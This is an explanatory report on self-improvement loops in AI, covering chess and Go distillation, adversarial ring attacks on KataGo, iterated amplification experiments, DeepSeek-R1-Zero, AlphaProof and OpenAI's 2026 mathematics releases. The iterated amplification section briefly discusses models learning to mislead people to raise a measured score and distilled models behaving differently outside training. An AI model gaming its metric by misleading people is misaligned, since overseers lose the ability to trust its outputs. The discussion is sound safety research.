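Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used chess to test how much search a single network can absorb, separating distillation from the rest of the loop. They took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had the chess program Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken one processor about 24 years. They then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimates.

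The finished network rates each legal move once and plays the highest-rated one, without looking at the replies. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because people resign lost games that a program would play on, because programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, or because ratings from the two groups of opponents are not comparable. The player also had some help from search, as it used Stockfish when several moves looked winning to avoid drifting between winning plans.

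Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program trained the same way. Both used 400 simulations per move when they searched. "Policy alone" plays the network's most likely move, and "values alone" picks the move leading to the position with the best estimated value.

| Player | Elo rating | Chess puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy alone | 1,777 | 56.1% |
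| AlphaZero, values alone | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy alone | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, values alone | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The largest network solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search, so it had learned much of what search finds. It was still rated 412 Elo points below the Stockfish setting used to train it, which means an expected score of about 9% against that setting under the Elo formula.

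Larger networks and better-designed ones both came closer to Stockfish. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers but kept the number of parameters the same, results stopped improving at about 16 layers. They also report that the networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, outperform theirs at a comparable size and with less computation, because the Leela team adapted the design to chess. The limit for a given number of parameters therefore depends on the network's design.

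### Where the loop stops

The loop can stop improving for two reasons. First, search may no longer find better moves than the network does, either because the network already plays perfectly, as in Jones's small games, or because the search is too short to expose the remaining mistakes. Second, search may still find better moves, but the network cannot learn them because it is too small or its design does not suit the task.

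In the larger games, the network seems to have been the main limit. Search added more than 2,000 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's finished network and almost 700 to AlphaZero's chess policy in the tournament above. Search was therefore still producing better moves for the network to learn from, even though the training curves had nearly flattened. Much longer training might have closed some of the gap, since neither program trained until progress stopped.

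The level at which self-play stops improving does not depend on human skill. The training targets are the search's choices and the results of games, which contain no information about how well people play, so progress has no reason to slow near human level. Jones looked for sudden jumps in strength as computation increased and found smooth curves. Silver and colleagues report that in chess, AlphaZero overtook the already superhuman Stockfish after four hours of training and kept training for several hours more. A small enough network could level off below a competent amateur. The networks, searches and training budgets of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero took them far above the best human players before they levelled off.

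### The attacks on KataGo

A program can play far above human level on average and still have weaknesses that people do not. Wang and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, which learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to the network's parameters.

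The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The team blocked this attack with a simple rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained a new adversary against the patched version.

The new adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million simulations per move, which take more than an hour on expensive home hardware, the adversary still won 72%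 of 50 games.

The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied its games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

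The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary, forming a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier argument that such cycles become less common in games like Go as players get stronger, but their result is an exception. Ideal self-play would end at a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, but KataGo had not reached one despite being far stronger than human players.

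KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games from positions that arise in the attack. The original adversary then won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% at 4,096 simulations per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary searched for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the design behind most language models, and trained it from scratch by self-play.

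| Defence | Adversary's win rate | Defender's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, new adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final adversary from the rounds | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

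The defences made attacks harder. For example, the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096. But every defence still lost to a newly trained adversary, usually through another version of the ring attack that differed from earlier ones in ways a person would find trivial.

The two-player version of DORA has a similar weakness. It beat top human players, but an opponent that Bakhtin and colleagues trained specifically against it won 90.5% of their games. They point out that when players move simultaneously, as in Diplomacy, exploiting a fixed program is much easier than training one that is hard to exploit, because the exploiter does not have to balance the probabilities of its own moves precisely.

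Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the problem in Go, since the transformer result makes the older network design an unlikely cause. An opponent at the learner's own level makes learning possible but shares its blind spots. If neither copy knows how to attack a ring of stones, the learner never has to learn to defend one. This is still a hypothesis, and Tseng and colleagues also consider a more general weakness of neural networks. They suggest training against a more varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar's league did, or finding attacks with less computation. In their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

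## Can the work of many weak steps be trained into one stronger model?

The games covered so far have rules that determine the winner, but most useful tasks don't. Iterated amplification is a proposal for running the same kind of loop on those tasks. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A person cannot reliably judge the designs at a glance, and learning from results would mean waiting about ten years for each one. But a person can split the question into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost and which passengers it would serve badly, have copies of a model answer them, and then combine the answers.

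### How iterated amplification works

Four processes run at the same time:

1. A person works on a question with the help of M, the current model. The person asks M a sub-question, reads the answer, asks another, and after a fixed number of these writes down a final answer.
2. A separate model, the predictor, learns from records of these sessions what the person would ask and conclude.
3. The predictor takes the person's place and works with copies of M on many more questions.
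4. M trains on the questions and final answers from step 3. It does not see how the predictor split the questions, so it may learn to reach the answers by a different and faster route.

M answers at random at first, so only the questions that the person can answer unaided produce useful training data. Once M has learned to answer those, the person can split slightly harder questions into parts for M to answer, and M then learns to answer the harder questions too. Each round adds one level of splitting, which multiplies the number of smallest parts. If every question splits into five parts, a question ten levels deep has almost 10 million smallest parts, yet no session involves more than five sub-questions.

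Iterated amplification differs from expert iteration mainly in where the training signal comes from. In Hex and Go, the rules determine who wins, independently of the network. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the method, says that expert iteration reinforces an existing signal, while iterated amplification builds one from scratch. In iterated amplification, what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the person splits the question and weighs the parts, which makes some mistakes harder to correct. When AlphaGo Zero overrated a position, it lost games from there, and the results lowered its estimate. If a person habitually forgets to ask about maintenance costs, no comparable result corrects the omission, and every later model learns it.

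Christiano and colleagues proposed the method partly for safety. When people cannot judge a task directly, developers often train on something easier to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are. A capable model may then learn to raise the measure by misleading people. Christiano and colleagues hoped that a model trained with iterated amplification would learn what people want as it became more capable.

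The argument for this works round by round. Suppose the current model does what its user intends. A person who directs several copies of it should then produce work the user would endorse, because each copy handles a limited task and the person decides how to use the results. If the next model learns to do the same work, a step called distillation, it will be more capable and still aligned, and the argument applies again. This could fail at either step, because copies that are harmless individually may combine badly, and the distilled model may match the answers in training but behave differently elsewhere. Some commentators consider distillation the hardest part to make safe, and expect the necessary restrictions to leave such models less capable than those trained without them.

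### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five small computational tasks. A hand-written algorithm did the splitting and combining in place of a person.

| Task | Question | Calls to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | If each of 64 items points to an item, where does a chain of k pointers lead? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | If 64 variables are defined in terms of one another, what is the value of one of them? | 6,000 |
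| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains this point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many one-way links separate two points in a network of 64 points? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | 10,000 |

The permutation task shows how the levels build on each other. To find the item 13 steps from x, the algorithm queries M for the item 6 steps from x, queries it again for the item 6 steps past that one, and looks up the last step directly. Questions about 2 or 3 steps need only lookups, so M learns to answer those first. The algorithm can then use M to answer questions about 4 to 7 steps, and later 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63.

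The team compared this with supervised learning, in which a model trains on answers known to be correct. Iterated amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, without giving M the correct answers to the full questions. It needed only the thousands of calls listed in the table, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for supervised learning, because the splitting rules are much simpler to learn than the tasks. However, it used about twice as much computation per question, since the predictor and the copies of M have to produce the training targets.

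Christiano and colleagues aimed to match supervised learning, and their result shows that the loop can be stable and efficient without an outside reward if someone already knows a good way to split the task. They acknowledge that the result does not show whether people can split interesting real-world problems, or whether a model could learn to do so by imitating people.

### Do hard tasks split into parts?

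Their argument that real problems will split well enough relies on a comparison with organizations, which often achieve things that no member could achieve alone. Copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people, since they have no careers or competing interests to manage. They can also work one after another on tasks that can't be done in parallel. The collaboration doesn't have to be efficient, because M can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one.

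The research organization Ought tested the idea with people who had little time or saw only part of a problem. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a 2018 experiment in which 103 programmers took ten-minute turns on mathematical programming problems. Each problem would have taken one programmer working alone 20 to 90 minutes. At each turn, a new programmer received the problem and the notes and code that earlier programmers had left. In 48 hours of combined work, they started 40 problems and solved four.

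This is weak evidence against splitting, because most players were new to working this way and only 25 of the problems had a chain of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players. One participant recalled making the most progress when the notes included a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On other problems, reading the notes took up the whole ten minutes.

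A later experiment by Ought (2020) came closer to iterated amplification, because the participants worked on separate parts of a tree. One person read a film review, made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, and supported the claim with sub-claims and short quotations. A second reader added quotations that counted against it. Judges who had not read the review each assessed one step of the argument at a time, and a claim passed only if every step passed. The setup resembles debate between models, except that no judge sees the whole argument.

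Without any evidence, the judges could not tell true claims from false ones. With the full tree, they accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. However, Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' ratings after seeing the results, and under two other rules only 60% of the accepted claims were true. The judges often disagreed widely about the same step. A shallower version of the tree, with quotations but no sub-claims, did about as well as the full one, so the experiment does not show that more splitting helps.

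The mistakes show that splitting can lose information spread across a review. One reviewer called a film's activists "kids" and "brats", which seems to support the false claim that they are in high school. Remarks scattered through the review show that they are adults, but no short quotation makes this clear. Another review might take two paragraphs to describe what makes a film innovative without using the word.

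Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) applied splitting to whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They used versions of the language model GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the books in their training set averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote and compared summaries at different levels without having to read the whole book, so the method saved human work but still depended on new human data.

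The team tested the models on 40 popular books published in 2020, and people who had read the books rated the summaries. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as did some human summaries. But the model's average was well below the human average, and many of its summaries read like lists of events. The model also mistook a request for the heroine's hand for a dance in *Pride and Prejudice* for a marriage proposal, having seen only that passage.

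Wu and colleagues warn that splitting the text could be fundamentally limiting. In a mystery, an early detail may not seem important until many chapters later. A model that learned where to divide the text might handle some of these cases better than one that cuts at fixed points. It would still miss a growing resentment between two characters if each sign of it were too minor to include in a chapter's summary.

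Part of the difficulty came from GPT-3's short context. By 2025 some models could take in 200,000 tokens, which is longer than many novels, so developers no longer have to split those books. The difficulty remains for material that does not fit, such as the literature of an entire research field. The experiment also tested only half of the loop, since Wu and colleagues did not train a single model to go directly from book to summary, which would have required a much larger context than their models had.

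### Do the errors add up?

Splitting a task creates more places for it to go wrong. If an answer depends on 20 sub-answers, each 99% reliable with independent errors, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If each sub-answer in turn depends on 20 parts that are 99% reliable, the chance that all 400 parts are right is below 2%. A single mistake often spoils a calculation or a computer program, though other results can survive one. For example, a slightly wrong cost estimate may still leave the better transit design ahead.

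The experiments show both gradual and sudden failure. Wu and colleagues found that people rated the full-book summaries lower than the summaries from any individual step, and attribute this to errors accumulating from level to level. In the relay experiment, one wrong line of code survived to the end of a chain of 41 players. The program was too large for anyone to find the line in ten minutes, and the error probably contributed to the group's failure to solve the problem.

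Repetition can reduce random errors. If three copies answer each sub-question and the majority answer is used, an error rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%, and all 20 sub-answers are right more than 99% of the time. Distillation may also reduce random errors, for the same reason that the chess models in an earlier section outplayed the people they had imitated. Neither method removes errors that every copy makes, and copies of the same model are likely to share many errors.

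Some tasks allow a direct check. In the shortest-path task, the algorithm queries M for the next point on a route, then tests whether a link to that point exists. If not, it returns a question mark instead of building on the error. Even so, Christiano and colleagues report a slight loss of accuracy with each additional level of splitting, because a deeper question needs several correct answers from the level below. The check works because a link either exists or does not, but a model that summarizes summaries has no equally simple way to catch errors such as misreading the "hand" in *Pride and Prejudice*, which referred to a dance.

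### Reasoning models as a source of training data

Current versions of this idea mostly don't use a person to split the question. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working before it answers. It may try several approaches, detect a mistake and start again. This working is a form of amplification, and the next model can learn to reach the same answer with less of it. In mathematics, the selection step often compares the final answer with a known one, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

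In January 2025, one commentator argued that much of the value of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 lay in the training data it could produce for its successors. Whenever o1 reaches the right answer after many false starts, the developer can delete the failed attempts and train the next model on the clean solution. That model starts with better intuition, so its own long reasoning can solve harder problems. By this argument, a model that searches for a short time can match a model hundreds or thousands of times larger that answers at once, so its output is like training data from a model that does not exist yet. A company might keep its most expensive model private and sell a cheaper one trained on that model's output.

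The same commentator doubted that the method would carry over to very different tasks. A model that becomes excellent at programming does not automatically become good at booking plane tickets, and most tasks lack clear rules like those of Go for judging the result. Even in mathematics, a proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows but not that it is worth proving. Without such transfer, the new training might raise test scores once, and progress would then continue at its earlier pace.

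Others replied that the successor could be a larger model. A developer could train a bigger network on the output of a smaller one that reasons at length, train the bigger network to reason as well, and repeat. Expert iteration permits this because any network that accepts the right inputs can learn from the results of a search. Jones's experiments with Hex suggest why a larger successor would be useful. More training helped a network of a given size less and less, while a larger one could keep improving.

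If the successor is larger, however, part of the improvement comes from the added parameters, and the loop depends on having enough chips to train and run bigger models. The participants in the discussion did not know the sizes of o1 and o3, and one believed that both used the same underlying model. The progress from o1 to o3 is therefore poor evidence of what the loop can do for a network of fixed size.

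### Repeating the loop at the same size

A simple calculation shows how the gains can run out when a model of fixed size trains on its own amplified output. Suppose a developer has no verifier, so the model makes five attempts at each question and then trains on the majority answer. Every question has two possible answers. At the start, the model is right 60% of the time on "easier" questions, which make up 70% of the total, and 40% of the time on "harder" ones. If distillation is perfect, its success rates develop as follows:

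| Rounds completed | Easier questions | Harder questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| 1 | 68% | 32% | 57% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% | 63% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 68% |

The overall score climbs towards 70% and stops there, because voting no longer changes any answers. By then, the model also gives the same wrong answer to each of the harder questions almost every time. With a perfect verifier, the model could instead train on its correct attempts at these questions and improve its score on them too.

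Real experiments are harder to interpret, because a larger model often helps at some stage. In rStar-Math, a system from early 2025, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters went through four rounds of searching for solutions and training on those that passed its checks. A much larger model supplied the data for the first round, so only the later rounds show what the smaller model could do with its own output. The researchers also reported results for three other models, but those learned from data that the 7-billion-parameter model produced in its final round, rather than from their own output.

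*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* examines training without a teacher. Its title gives a less optimistic finding, that this training amplifies a model's ability but the gains do not compound. A gain compounds if it makes the next round of training more productive, as happened in AlphaGo Zero. Without compounding, a developer can benefit from extra computation once but cannot keep increasing that benefit by repeating the procedure.

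Gains also compound only on questions where extra computation still improves the answers. Christiano and colleagues arranged this by hand, making the problems larger, up to a fixed maximum, whenever M predicted the combined answers with at least 85% accuracy. If the problems had stayed small, M would have learned to answer them in one pass, and splitting them further would not have improved it.

### Copying a player and copying how it improves

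A critic of alignment plans based on imitation raised a different objection in an online discussion. The critic argued that training a network to copy a finished AlphaZero is easy, but training one to copy the process by which AlphaZero improves is much harder. In the critic's proposed test, AlphaZero trains at chess until it reaches an Elo rating of 2,500, about grandmaster level. Another network is trained on records of every stage from random play to that point. Its weights are then frozen, and it has to continue the improvement to 3,500.

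The critic was confident that this would fail, because AlphaZero improves by playing huge numbers of games and adjusting its weights afterward. The same would apply to a person who goes from confusion to expertise over several months. A model that imitates the person today may capture what they know, but it would not learn what they will learn next year. If so, replacing a person with an imitation in the amplification step would lose much of what makes people useful in research.

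One reply was that a language model could work through the improvement in text. A Go board with a value estimate for each of its 361 points takes up a few hundred tokens, so a context of 200,000 tokens holds about 200 boards. The model could write out the positions that follow from its most promising moves, use them to correct its estimate of the current position, and then train on the corrected estimate. The critic did not dispute that this might work, but pointed out that the model's weights would still have to change along the way.

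In the loops described so far, the developer supplies that part of the process by running amplification and training again. Once a model leaves the loop, it stops improving, except for what it can work out within its context. If developers instead let it keep learning, the safety of the original imitation no longer determines how it will behave. The critic's example was an agent that learns Pac-Man from people who are kind to the ghosts. If further training rewards only the score, the agent will soon stop being kind to them.

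## Has the loop worked for language models in mathematics and code?

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check a language model's work, but the checks differ in strength. Checking only the final answer can miss bad reasoning, and a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. A formal proof that passes a proof checker establishes the statement exactly as written.

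### Training on solutions that reach the right answer

An early loop was STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), published in 2022 by Zelikman and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues count among the founding works in the area. Zelikman's team showed a language model a few examples of written-out reasoning, then had it reason through a large set of questions with known answers. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, trained the model on it, and repeated. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. This lets the model train on harder questions, but a model that has been given the answer can write steps that don't lead to it.

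"Beyond Human Data", a 2023 paper by Singh and colleagues, described ReST-EM, a similar loop that drew many solutions to each problem and did not use the hint. It checked solutions to programming problems by running tests. A few rounds improved the models more than training on human-written solutions did. The loop still relied on people to write the problems, the answers and the tests.

Both methods learn only from successes. If a model solves a problem once in 16 attempts, both methods discard the other 15. Reinforcement learning can also use the failed attempts, by making them less likely.

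### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero in January 2025 and described it in *Nature* that September. DeepSeek trained it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned to predict text. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that DeepSeek skipped the usual next stage, in which a model imitates worked examples. A fixed prompt told the model to write its reasoning between two markers and then give an answer. The model earned one reward for accuracy and another for following this format. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the accuracy reward was 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics or programming problem and 0 otherwise. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

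DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimization. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and each solution gets a score, called its advantage, that compares it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For a group of 16 solutions, counting only the accuracy reward, the advantages are as follows:

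| Correct solutions out of 16 | Advantage of each correct solution | Advantage of each wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

The method compares each attempt with the group average, which estimates how well the model usually does on that problem. A rare success is therefore strongly reinforced, while the model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves. Other versions of reinforcement learning train a separate network to make this estimate. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that DeepSeek avoided one for efficiency.

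The loop has no tree search. Its amplification consists of making many attempts and reasoning at length.

DeepSeek tested R1-Zero on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing rarely works. DeepSeek reports a score of 15.6% before training, and Nature Asia's summary of the journal article gives 77.9% after it. DeepSeek-R1, a later version that added training under human supervision, scored 79.8%, so the added training made little difference to this score. DeepSeek added it largely because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages.

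Both models also did well in programming contests, but R1 had not yet improved much on some software engineering tasks. One likely reason is that contest problems are short and come with tests, while a change to a large program can take much longer to test and can break something the tests do not cover.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) questions two popular readings of the result. The study found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already stopped to reconsider its own work before any reinforcement learning, behaviour that DeepSeek had reported as an "aha moment" during training. Solutions also grew longer as the scores rose, and part of this growth can come from a flaw in the training method, though many readers took it as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. The method divides each solution's advantage by its length, so a wrong solution of 4,000 tokens gets only a quarter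 of the penalty per token that one of 1,000 tokens gets, and training discourages long mistakes less than short ones.

The same study removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation, and reached 43.3% on the 2024 AIME with a 7-billion-parameter model. The loop therefore works for other developers and for much smaller models. The "aha moment" finding leaves open how much of the gain is new ability rather than ability the base model already had but rarely used.

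### AlphaProof

A proof can't be graded by comparing a final number with an answer key, so Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check.

A proof in Lean is built from commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. Suppose the goal is to show that the sum of two even numbers is even. The first tactic writes the numbers as 2k and 2m, so the goal is now to find a whole number whose double is 2k + 2m. The second supplies k + m. The third carries out the algebra, and no goals remain. If the second tactic had supplied k × m instead, the algebra would fail and Lean would reject the proof.

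This turns proving into something like a one-player game. The position is the list of remaining goals, a move is a tactic, and the player wins when the list is empty. AlphaProof plays it with a pre-trained language model and a search based on AlphaZero's. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes an important change to the search. A tactic can split a goal into several subgoals that all need proofs, so the search works first on the one that looks hardest. For example, suppose one tactic leaves two subgoals that seem to need 3 and 12 more steps, while another leaves one that seems to need 8. If the longest branch determines a position's value, the first tactic counts as 12 steps from a proof, so the second looks better.

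This kind of loop needs many problems, and people have written relatively little mathematics in Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the team trained a version of its language model Gemini to translate ordinary problem statements into Lean. The team started with about a million problems, and Nature Asia reports that the translations came to 80 million formal statements. The translations did not need to be faithful, because AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove each statement. If the translator dropped a condition and made a true statement false, AlphaProof could still learn from a correct disproof. AlphaProof was trained on each proof that Lean accepted, which prepared it for harder problems.

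AlphaProof also ran this loop on single problems during the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. It generated variations of a contest problem, such as special cases or the same claim with an extra assumption. It trained on the ones it could prove and continued until it solved the original. The network therefore improved while it worked on the problem, whereas ordinary search uses extra computation but keeps the network fixed.

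AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The four perfect solutions earned 28 of 42 points, at the top of the silver-medal range. A gold medal required 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

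The comparison favours the systems because they had more time. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days for others. People had also translated the problems into Lean by hand. Training took a great deal of computation. *NanoProof* (2026), which describes a similar open prover, reports using less than one ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. NanoProof solved 50.8% of a standard set of formal contest problems with 16 attempts at each, so far less computation can still produce a working prover, though one far from Olympiad medals.

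### From board games to mathematical reasoning

In both systems, the language model learns from its own attempts at the kind of problem that it will later face. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues tested a more indirect route, in which a language model learns from a game program's search and then takes a mathematics test. Their method, described by Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, has four steps:

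1. A program similar to MuZero learns each of four small games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello, by playing against itself.
2. The trained program runs 50 simulations from each of many positions. It records its chosen move, a leading alternative and a likely reply, and the team replays these in the game to make sure they are legal.
3. Software turns each record into a written explanation that ends with the chosen move. The team adds simple questions about the board, for a total of 15,600 examples.
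4. The language model writes its own answer to each example. A frozen teacher model, which can see the explanation, gives its probabilities for every next token, and the language model shifts towards them.

The team also ran a control in which a simple program chose the moves by fixed rules, without search. The table gives the average score on six mathematics tests.

| Language model | Before training | After learning from the rule-following program | After learning from search |
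|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

The smallest model gained 12.5 points with search and 9.8 in the control without search. It was a base model with no training in answering questions, so it may have gained partly by learning to work through a problem and put a final answer in the required form, which it could learn from either set of examples. For the stronger models, search gave little or no gain over the control.

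Search helped more with games. On 15 unfamiliar games, the smallest model's win rate rose from 15% to 45%, compared with 35% for the control. Greater variety also seemed to help, since examples from games with altered rules raised the same model's mathematics average to 39.2.

The experiment transfers the results of expert iteration to a language model once, but the model never guides the next round of search, so the loop isn't closed. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that self-play in games could improve a language model's mathematics far beyond its starting level.

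### Research problems in 2026

AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, and researchers have turned to unsolved problems. These problems have no answer key for training a model or measuring its success.

Lean can still check proofs of open problems. In one large evaluation, an AI agent that wrote proofs in Lean resolved 9 of 353 such problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. A simpler agent that only alternated between writing a proof and checking it with Lean solved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest ones. Much of this success therefore came from amplification and a good verifier when the agents were run.

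OpenAI has made the largest claims. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that in May 2026 an unreleased model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians checked this result closely. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, OpenAI sent them the proof privately, and nine of them signed a 19-page companion paper. The ten results that followed in August had less human review. The accompanying file listed them as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not begun.

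In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model worked for about 88 hours, and that formalizing and checking the proof took another 17. The claim remains controversial. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who were working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

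On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. The claims include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. These figures do not give a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant and one group can contain several papers on the same discovery.

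Most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two exceptions: the result related to the Riemann hypothesis, which people edited for readability, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that such a proof does not establish that a result is new or important. Someone also has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. A mistranslated statement did no harm in AlphaProof's training, but here Lean would have verified a different theorem from the one claimed.

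The other results depend on checks by human readers or OpenAI, and a company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

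In late November, Infobae still reported a total of three withdrawals. This is weak evidence that the other manuscripts are correct, because checking hundreds of research papers takes far longer than two months. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would show how selective the release was. The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release have not endorsed the results.

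### What people supplied

Developers often describe these systems as learning without human examples. The description is accurate for one part of each system's training:

| System | What it did without | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games | The rules of Go and a network design suited to the board |
| STaR and ReST-EM | Human reasoning for most training problems | Pretraining text, problems, answers and tests; for STaR, a few worked examples |
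| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Worked examples after pretraining | Pretraining text, problems with checkable answers, the prompt |
| AlphaProof | Human proofs for most training problems | Pretraining text, a library of formal proofs, about a million problems, the translated contest problems |
| Self-play search distillation | Human games and commentary | The rules of the games, the format of the explanations, a pretrained language model |
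| OpenAI's unreleased model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Outsiders cannot trace all of these inputs for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the reinforcement learning used reasoning data from unknown sources. The pretraining text is an even larger gap, because internet text includes textbooks, solved contest problems and discussions in which people correct their own mistakes. The "aha moment" in DeepSeek-V3-Base may come from such text.

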